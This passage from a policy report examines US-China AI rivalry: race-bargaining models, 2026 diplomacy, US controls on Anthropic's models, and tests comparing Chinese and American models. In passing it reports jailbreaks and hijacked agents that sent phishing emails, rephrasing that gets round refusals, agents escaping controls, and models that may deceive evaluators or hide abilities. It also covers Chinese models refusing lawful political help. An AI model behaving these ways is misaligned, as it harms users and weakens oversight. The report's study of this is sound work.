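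Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes permanently. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the follower gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

Whether the states reach a deal depends on how far apart they are. A follower that is too close would rather try to win, and a leader that is too far ahead has no reason to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the follower refuses a deal when it is one discovery behind, both states accept at two, and the leader refuses at three or more. They call this the *Goldilocks effect*. It arises when the stakes of transformative AI are high and the benefits of ordinary AI are moderate. If ordinary AI is worth little, a distant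 follower gives up, so a large gap can end the race without a deal. If ordinary AI is worth a lot, the states won't make a deal at any gap.

High stakes help the two sides reach a deal because they make the leader take a close follower seriously. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the follower became willing to make a deal at any gap, but the leader would no longer make one at all.

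A leader that wants a follower to drop out of the race often does better to offer technology than cash. If the leader paid the follower to stop its research, the gap would grow until the follower was no longer a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would refuse. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. In the model, the bargain holds for some parameter values even if the leader can't tell whether the follower is secretly doing research.

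The historical precedent is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a plain ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without such weapons, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, demanded something in return, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons today, but only nine have. The treaty is not the only reason, since many of the others rely on an ally's nuclear protection. Some studies also find that countries given civilian help were more likely to seek a bomb.

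In the earlier model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a runner-up still in contention was the most dangerous, because it could win only by taking risks. In this model, being in contention also gives it bargaining power. Whether a middling lead ends in recklessness or a deal therefore depends on whether the two states can negotiate. Neither model gives the gap in months, so neither can show whether a half-year lead falls in that middle range. AI is also harder to divide than nuclear technology, because an AI model that helps with medicine or software may also help build the next one.

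### The 2026 talks between the United States and China

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At their second meeting, in Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The two governments described the terms almost identically but used different names for the technology. The White House called it "Super Intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, still called it artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026).

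Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

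After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is broader. It says Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no specific military commitment.

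None of these terms limits how capable either country's AI may become or how fast it develops. The incident channel could still reduce the danger of the kind of standoff Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because a government whose data centre had failed could ask the other whether it was responsible before retaliating. Exchanging testing methods is a modest form of the knowledge-sharing in Stafford and Trager's bargain, but China has not offered to stop anything in return.

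The size of the gap affected the talks mainly because Trump wanted to keep it. In September he put the American lead at one to two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and he was reluctant to add guardrails that might endanger it. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the meeting, Washington had announced its new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and the summit produced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported.

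If Trump's figure is right, the United States may be so far ahead that it sees little reason to offer China anything in return for restraint. On most public tests, the lead is four to eight months. A lead that small would make China a more serious competitor and give Washington more reason to make a deal. The true lead could be closer to Trump's figure if American companies are holding back much stronger models than Chinese companies are. Beijing can't easily check that, so the two governments may be negotiating with different estimates of the lead.

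## Why the leader's country might matter

The US and Chinese governments each want their own country to lead in AI. Whether anyone else should prefer one of them to lead depends on what a state can do with a leading developer based there. The state can give the developer orders, or use the developer's AI itself through its army, police or intelligence services. Its courts, legislature and elections determine whether anyone can stop that use or undo it later. Two states with the same legal power to seize a model could still differ greatly in what they would do with it and for how long.

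### What a home state can make a developer do

In 2026 the United States showed how much power a home state has even without a licensing law. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up early government access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to justify compulsory licensing.

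Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), no government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

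Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department probably relied on export rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. Those rules fit a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, fairly well, but are a poorer fit for ordinary users, because someone who sends questions to a model on Anthropic's servers never receives the weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that legislators doubted existing law covered it.

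The two sides also disputed the facts. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let named partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report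 malicious activity.

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure but without a formal order, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. It objected to making this the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The restriction lasted two weeks. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that companies go along with such requests because resisting would probably be worse for them. The administration reportedly finished its framework for early access in August and kept it secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

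A home state can also try to steer research before there is a product to release. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a December report in The New York Times that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, both companies had found weaknesses in codes that protect the internet. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to leave such work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and had restricted access to the findings. But they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and they appear to be continuing the work.

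The American government has found it easier to stop a developer than to make it cooperate. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time it had done so to an American company, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts. These measures punished Anthropic but did not make it accept the government's terms, and the company challenged the label in court.

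China's formal powers are broader. Its 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a separate regulation requires suppliers of network products to report security flaws to the government. A Chinese developer whose model could find such flaws might have to tell the state about them first. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, grants that this worry has some validity. But he cites researchers who found the regulation unclear about who counts as a supplier and doubted that the responsible ministry could handle all the reports.

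Beijing can also influence which chips its developers buy. In May 2026 Washington reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had delivered none by late that month. Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) puts more of the blame on American conditions, including a share of the revenue for the US government and testing in the United States.

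Either state could therefore probably stop a leading model from reaching the public, or get early access to it. The two states differ more in what a company can do in response. Anthropic defied the Pentagon, sued, and still had the top-ranked model at the end of the year. A Chinese company in the same position would have to take its case to courts that answer to the Communist Party.

### The case for a democratic lead

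Dictators need large numbers of people to watch, arrest and sometimes shoot others, and those people can refuse. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that powerful AI could remove this limit, which would make repression cheaper and more thorough, and dictators harder to overthrow. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data on a scale that human officers alone could not have managed.

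Economic research supports part of this. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared records of unrest across China with government purchases of facial recognition. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then produced more new software for both commercial customers and the state. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import this technology from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States.

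These results contradict the idea that repression must hold back innovation. They don't show that advanced AI would make a dictatorship permanent, since facial recognition only helps human police find people. The argument for permanence depends on later AI systems that could replace the police.

Anthropic also argues that the first state to get a new capability can use it before others have defences. Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies and governments in both countries will feel more pressure to skip precautions. Anthropic thinks a large American lead would relieve that pressure and make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety.

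The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the US has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and curbed distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China can't match the newest ones until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. The gap in this second, worse scenario is about the same as today's gap on most public tests.

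In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. He hopes the whole world will eventually join.

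He also wants limits on how democracies use AI. He worries that a drone army would carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse, and that AI could work out the private details of every citizen's life from data the government can legally buy. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying bulk data for surveillance. When the government takes action against someone, he would give that person access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch for weapons used abroad. In an earlier essay, The Decoder reported, he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

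### Could a democracy undo a mistake?

The safeguards are essential to the case, because AI would free an elected government from its dependence on human enforcers just as it would free a dictator. What a democracy adds is a better chance that someone will stop the abuse. If a state has the same chance of ending an abuse each year, the average abuse lasts one divided by that chance, so

expected years of abuse = chance that abuse starts × 1 / (yearly chance that it ends)

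Some invented numbers show how much depends on the last term.

| | Chance that abuse starts | Yearly chance that it ends | Expected years of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, with working checks | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Country B, with few checks | 50% | 2% | 25 |
| Country A, after its leaders use AI to weaken the checks | 10% | 2% | 5 |

At first, Country B is five times as likely as Country A to begin abusing its AI, and its abuse lasts ten times as long, which makes it 50 times worse. If Country A's leaders use AI to escape courts and elections, most of its advantage disappears. People who favour a democratic lead are therefore relying on democratic institutions to survive the technology, and have to judge those institutions as they will be when it arrives.

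The American record in 2026 supports both confidence and worry. Anthropic could sue, Congress could hold hearings and propose laws, and the Constitution prevents Trump from being elected president again, whereas China abolished presidential term limits in 2018. But the Commerce Department shut off two models with an unpublished letter that stated no standard another company could follow. The Atlantic Council proposes that any such order require written findings, reach the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours and expire after 30 days unless the government has new evidence. De Mooy wants public thresholds for reviewing models, even if the tests themselves stay classified. These modest changes would make the reasons for an order much easier to challenge.

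How long a lead matters also depends on how long its abuses take to undo. If a government holds a decisive advantage for a year and then has to face voters, courts and rivals that have caught up, a bad decision may still do terrible damage, but others can reverse some of it. If the government uses that year to make itself impossible to remove, it no longer needs the lead to stay in power. The case for a democratic leader is strongest if AI could make power permanent and democratic checks would prevent this. It is much weaker if AI gives only a temporary advantage, or if it overwhelms the checks in every country.

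### Objections to the argument

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei, objects that a government's treatment of its own citizens doesn't show that it threatens anyone else. It argues that people outside a country should judge it by whether it is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic. The distinction is useful, but it leaves out the freedom of more than a billion Chinese people, which also matters. It also doesn't settle the comparison between China and the United States. Anthropic accuses the Chinese state of hacking governments and companies across the world, while Ding, writing in May 2026, mentions American military operations then under way in Iran.

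Ding's own criticism is mainly about speed. In January 2025 Amodei warned of AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's later paper put transformative AI in 2028. Ding also disputes the paper's claim that a state could field new military capabilities within weeks. In his research, he found that adopting earlier general-purpose technologies took decades. Electricity changed armies mostly through communications, transport and logistics. China has strong cloud-computing companies, but its businesses adopt cloud services at half the American rate. Chinese models could therefore equal American ones without giving China equal economic or military strength.

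If Ding is right, a lead of several months matters much less, and the long-term downsides of chip controls matter more. But some uses of AI don't have to wait for new factories or trained troops. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers could presumably work quickly too. Ding's history is a better guide to AI in factories and supply chains than to hacking, and he accepts that self-improving AI could spread faster than past technologies.

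Ding also rejects the idea that the choice is between American AI that protects freedom and Chinese AI that spreads repression. The American company Perplexity has offered subscribers Chinese models, including a version of DeepSeek's R1 that had been trained further to remove its censorship. Many people once expected the internet to spread democracy, and Ding suspects that people who expect AI to spread dictatorship are making a similar mistake in the opposite direction. Evidence on facial recognition exports suggests that the risk is real, but that much of it comes from buyers who already want to suppress unrest.

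Another objection is that talk of a race could itself do harm. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that it could do so even if nobody was yet racing, because it encourages haste and makes cooperation harder. In the terms of Armstrong's model, it raises enmity, which cancels some of the safety that a longer lead would otherwise allow. Anthropic's paper warns that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. But it also writes of a "race for global AI leadership" and calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, so the warning is unlikely to reassure readers in China.

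Companies that make the argument also gain from it. Chip controls weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and The Decoder reports that some critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition. Ding adds that many people qualified to criticise Anthropic's paper now work at the company or hope to. But others would gain from looser controls, including Nvidia, which reportedly now gets around 5% of its revenue from China, down from over 20%, and the Chinese officials who call the controls futile. Because both sides have something to gain, checking their evidence is a better way to choose between them than comparing their motives.

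### What the Chinese government wants

The argument that the US urgently needs a lead assumes that China is also trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers instead want AI that improves manufacturing, medicine, science and public services. Robots are a priority in the latest Five-Year Plan and for a new $138 billion state investment fund. China's military and security agencies also want AI, but they can get it without China reaching general intelligence first.

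Planned spending fits this account. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan compares Beijing's effort to the Manhattan Project only in chipmaking. American export controls helped provoke that effort, and Chinese-designed chips made up 41% of AI chip sales in China in 2025. Nvidia had held 90% or more of that market before 2023.

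It isn't clear how far China's focus on adoption reflects policy priorities and how far it reflects a shortage of chips and capital. Chan mentions both. If China prefers adoption, American developers could slow down with less fear of being overtaken. But if the shortage is the main reason, China might change course once it had enough chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba already talk about building general intelligence, and the government could take an interest in whatever they built. Chan recommends that the United States keep its lead and its chip controls, but put most of its effort into strengthening AI at home.

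Chinese officials and scholars mostly argue that no country should dominate AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. In May 2026 the Foreign Ministry said that China and the United States, as the two major AI powers, should work together on AI's development and governance. The Fudan researchers say Washington still thinks in binary terms, of keeping its dominance and stopping China from catching up. They cite Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan to put "U.S. values" into AI rules and then spread them worldwide. They think the two countries share responsibility for preventing criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, whichever country has the better model.

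They come closest to making a case for Chinese leadership when they describe an alternative path to an AI economy. Chinese companies offer strong open models cheaply or for free that developers elsewhere can build on, and China may be the first country to use AI on a large scale across industry and society. This would spread AI's benefits more widely than expensive closed models do, but it would also spread the capabilities that worry both governments.

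The Chinese position deserves the same suspicion as Anthropic's, because a country that is behind gains from sharing technology and from rules that keep the leader from extending its lead. Shared responsibility between governments also does nothing to protect citizens from their own state. But the shared dangers are real, and a country that expects to live under American rules has reason to question who sets them.

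### What other countries should want

Most people live in neither country. They need reliable access to AI, protection from whoever controls the strongest systems, and a way to influence decisions that could endanger them.

The Fable 5 shutdown showed how easily access can be lost. At the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt both the countries that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the shutdown order ever appeared in the official register of American regulations. Lutnick, who had signed the order, led talks at the summit on wider access to advanced models, Axios reported. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, it was still unclear in October whether the secret American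 framework barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Chinese open-weight models offer some protection, since nobody can switch off a copy that a hospital or ministry runs on its own machines. In mid-2026 they handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But a user still depends on the developer for the next version, and Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models closed. Companies subject to American export law may also face legal risks when they work with Chinese models.

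A country's interests therefore depend on its situation. A democracy allied with the United States can expect some share in an American-led coalition, and can expect the US government to listen to it more than China's would. A poor country outside both blocs may care more about cheap models it can run itself, and would lose from a plan that drives Chinese suppliers out of its market. Any country without nuclear weapons has reason to fear a leader strong enough to ignore it, even a friendly one, because the leader's next government might be less friendly.

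Two strong suppliers give smaller countries bargaining power over price and access. But close competition between them increases the pressure to cut corners on safety, and a catastrophe would spread beyond the leader's border. Many countries would probably do best with several competing suppliers of ordinary AI and a common rule on the most dangerous capabilities. That combination is hard to achieve because the companies that sell the ordinary models are also trying to build the dangerous systems.

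### A leader based in several countries

Spreading a developer across borders would not by itself free it from its home government's control. Anthropic's foreign employees and customers all lost access because of one letter from the American government. The members of Amodei's coalition would coordinate their policies, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the American government could still give orders to an American company.

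Allies already have some leverage. The most advanced AI depends on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Those governments could threaten to withhold supplies from a leader that abused its position. A cutoff would be slow to take effect, though, because the leader could keep using the chips it already had.

A multinational developer would need rules about which decisions require which governments' agreement. Suppose two countries host it, and each has an independent 10% chance in a given year of wanting to use the developer's AI for repression. If either can act alone, the chance of abuse is 19%. If both must agree, it is 1%. The opposite rule is better for emergencies. If each government has an independent 80% chance of recognising that a dangerous system must stop, the chance of a shutdown is 64% when both must agree and 96% when either can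 order it. So any member government should be able to halt the system, but using it against people should require unanimous agreement.

Real governments are less independent than this, because allies share intelligence, fears and sometimes political movements. A member could also seize the data centres on its own territory, despite any agreement it had signed. To prevent that, the members would have to divide the hardware, the model's weights or the keys that unlock them, so that no single country had a working system. This would make the developer slower and more expensive to run, which matters if a less cautious rival is close behind. China would also still see a group of democracies as one bloc. Including China would do more to reduce its fear of American domination, but the other members would then have to give a state they distrust the ability to see and stop their most capable AI.

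## What differs in practice between American and Chinese developers

The argument for a democratic lead is mostly about what governments might do with AI that doesn't exist yet. Researchers can run a narrower test on today's developers by asking Chinese and American models the same questions, and comparing what the companies publish and which rules they have to follow. A developer's country greatly affects what its models will say about Chinese politics, but has much less effect on the general moral views they express. On safety, some American companies look more like Chinese ones than like Anthropic.

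### Moral views and political figures

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the survey answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of thousands of people in both countries. One survey has 36 statements about moral values such as loyalty and equality. The other asks whether 19 actions, including divorce and euthanasia, can be justified. Each model took each survey 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese.

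Models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey about actions, their similarity was 0.30 higher to American respondents than to Chinese ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The developer's country changed that gap by only 0.03, and on the survey of moral values it had no detectable effect. The 0.03 figure excludes five models that refused to answer some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable.

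*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) used a test closer to ordinary chatbot use than a questionnaire, where answers can change with the wording. It asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. The developer's country mattered more in this test. Compared with Chinese models writing in Chinese, American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and less favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. That comparison changes both language and country, but the paper also found differences when it examined each separately.

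Even so, the models differed most along a dimension running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Another dimension, largely about attitudes to China, accounted for 11.3%. Google's and xAI's models were at opposite ends of the American range. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was more favourable to China and Russia, and Alibaba's to the United States and Europe. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

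Part of the language effect probably comes from the Chinese state. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that extra training on Chinese state media made an open-weight model more positive about China's leaders and institutions. Commercial models were also more positive when asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports this difference for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. American developers can therefore pass on Beijing's influence without meaning to.

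### What models refuse to say about China

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, typically 100 times each. The Chinese models refused far more often. Some of their answers were also false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The gap was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just weaker or more likely to refuse questions of any kind.

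Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent politics. They made three versions of each request, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Kimi gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

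In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested four Chinese coding models and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). Some of the test tasks touched on subjects such as Taiwanese independence.

| Test | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| 145 questions on Chinese politics, in Chinese | 10% to 60% | 0% to 3% |
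| Political requests set in China, in English | 86% | 23% |
| The same requests set in a foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| Coding tasks on topics sensitive in Beijing, in English | 8% to 80% | 2% (Claude only) |

Moving a request to China raised refusals by 62 percentage points among the Chinese models and by 23 among the American ones. But companies differ in how strictly they apply the limits. On the coding tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 8%, closer to Claude's 2% than to the 80% refused by MiniMax, another Chinese developer.

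The pattern also resembles what scholars have found in China's censorship of social media, which tolerates some criticism but suppresses attempts to organise. Liu and colleagues report that Chinese models refused 60% of requests to help mobilise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. The models also refused more often when asked to help mobilise people in support of the government. The study doesn't show that Chinese models are more restrictive about politics in general. The estimated gap on all political requests, compared with other harmful requests, was 18 points, but it wasn't statistically significant and vanished when the researchers left out two American models.

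Neither study proves that Chinese law caused the refusals. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in their sample released before new rules took effect in August 2023, refused least, but it also came out of a university. More direct evidence comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which, in its own account of a 2025 campaign, described companies improving their filters for politically sensitive content.

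Chinese models repeat official narratives less often in other languages than in Chinese. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from the American testing centre at NIST, found that the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A former State Department official argues in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that each new Chinese model is more closely aligned with these narratives. The Kimi result doesn't fit this claim well, since the model's score in Chinese was about the same as an older DeepSeek model's.

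### Resistance to misuse

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) was used, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, they sent phishing emails and stole login details.

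Eric Hartford, who makes open models with their refusals removed, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he argues that DeepSeek is easier to jailbreak because it spent less on safety training, and that open models in general have fewer safeguards. He also objects that CAISI used private tests and didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models or check American models for American bias.

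Some of this criticism is fair. Private tests are harder to game but also harder to check. The Commerce Secretary also used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". But CAISI included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Liu and colleagues partly answer the complaint about American bias, because their foreign settings included Washington and Atlanta, and the American models refused nothing there. Hartford's explanation about money is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing Chinese and American developers with similar budgets.

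Later tests haven't settled whose safeguards are better. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. But they had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability, so the results can't be used to compare safeguards.

A high refusal rate doesn't make a model safe. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence operations, warns that a model may refuse because it detects harm or because any mention of a sensitive subject sets off a filter. When Liu and colleagues rephrased requests that Chinese models had refused in English, they got help 74.5% of the time. Rephrasing worked much less often on Claude and Gemini.

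### Can users retrain the difference away?

Anyone with a model's weights can train it further, as Perplexity did to remove censorship from DeepSeek's R1. Developers can also remove censorship by distilling a new model from the old one. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes how CTGT, a San Francisco company, did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model's answer to a question about detention camps for Uyghurs was that there was no evidence they existed, whereas the new model's answer was that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

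This doesn't always work. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it. CTGT designed its model for financial reasoning, so the training material may explain the difference, but neither result shows that. A company that builds on Chinese weights therefore has to test its own version for censorship.

Refusals are the easiest part of a model's political censorship to find and remove. Evasive answers are harder to spot, and Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models gave them to 23% of political requests in Chinese but only 2% in English. A company that tests its retrained model only in English could miss most of them. Users can also make a model more dangerous by retraining it, because the methods that remove political censorship can remove safeguards against hacking.

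### Safety testing and disclosure

Chinese developers publish very little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026, as reported in Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results by launch day. SemiAnalysis used a strict method. It counted every size of a model separately, didn't apply a flagship's results to its smaller versions, and ignored general statements that a company tests its models. It also cautions that companies may run tests they don't publish. DeepSeek, for example, says it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks.

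The American record is better but uneven. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has independent experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, well ahead of every Chinese company graded. Meta and xAI got a D, the same as China's Z.ai and DeepSeek, while Alibaba got a D−. The index gives a lot of credit for published information, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little may get a lower grade.

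In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, much like those of the leading American companies. Getting China's commercial developers to follow such a framework and publish the results is harder than deciding what to test.

American and Chinese developers also differ in what they disclose about accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described incidents in which their agents broke into systems or escaped controls. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville looked for similar disclosures in Chinese technical papers. The papers describe agents exploiting network access and crashing internal systems, but none reports an agent that broke out of a properly secured test environment or harmed an outside company. That could be because Chinese agents are less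 capable, because the companies were lucky, or because the companies did not disclose such incidents.

### What the law requires

China has had binding national rules for generative AI since 2023. Services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values". If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* counts 611 services and 306 apps that had registered by November 2025. The CAC also audits models, focusing strongly on their answers to politically sensitive questions.

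Chinese policy is less developed on the dangers central to this report. A government framework of September 2026 warns that models might acquire resources without permission, deceive their evaluators or hide what they can do. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) found that the government had no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models for such risks.

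The United States has more expertise than China but little federal law on AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI can't block a release. Since April 2024, government laboratories have also tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The main binding safety rules come from a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to state officials.

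China's compulsory checks mainly cover a model's output, while California's law mainly covers what developers disclose. Colville points out that neither country's national government requires developers to tell the public about a serious AI incident, though China requires them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. The Chinese state can also limit what companies publish, even when they are willing to share more. Z.ai set up a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases.

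### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

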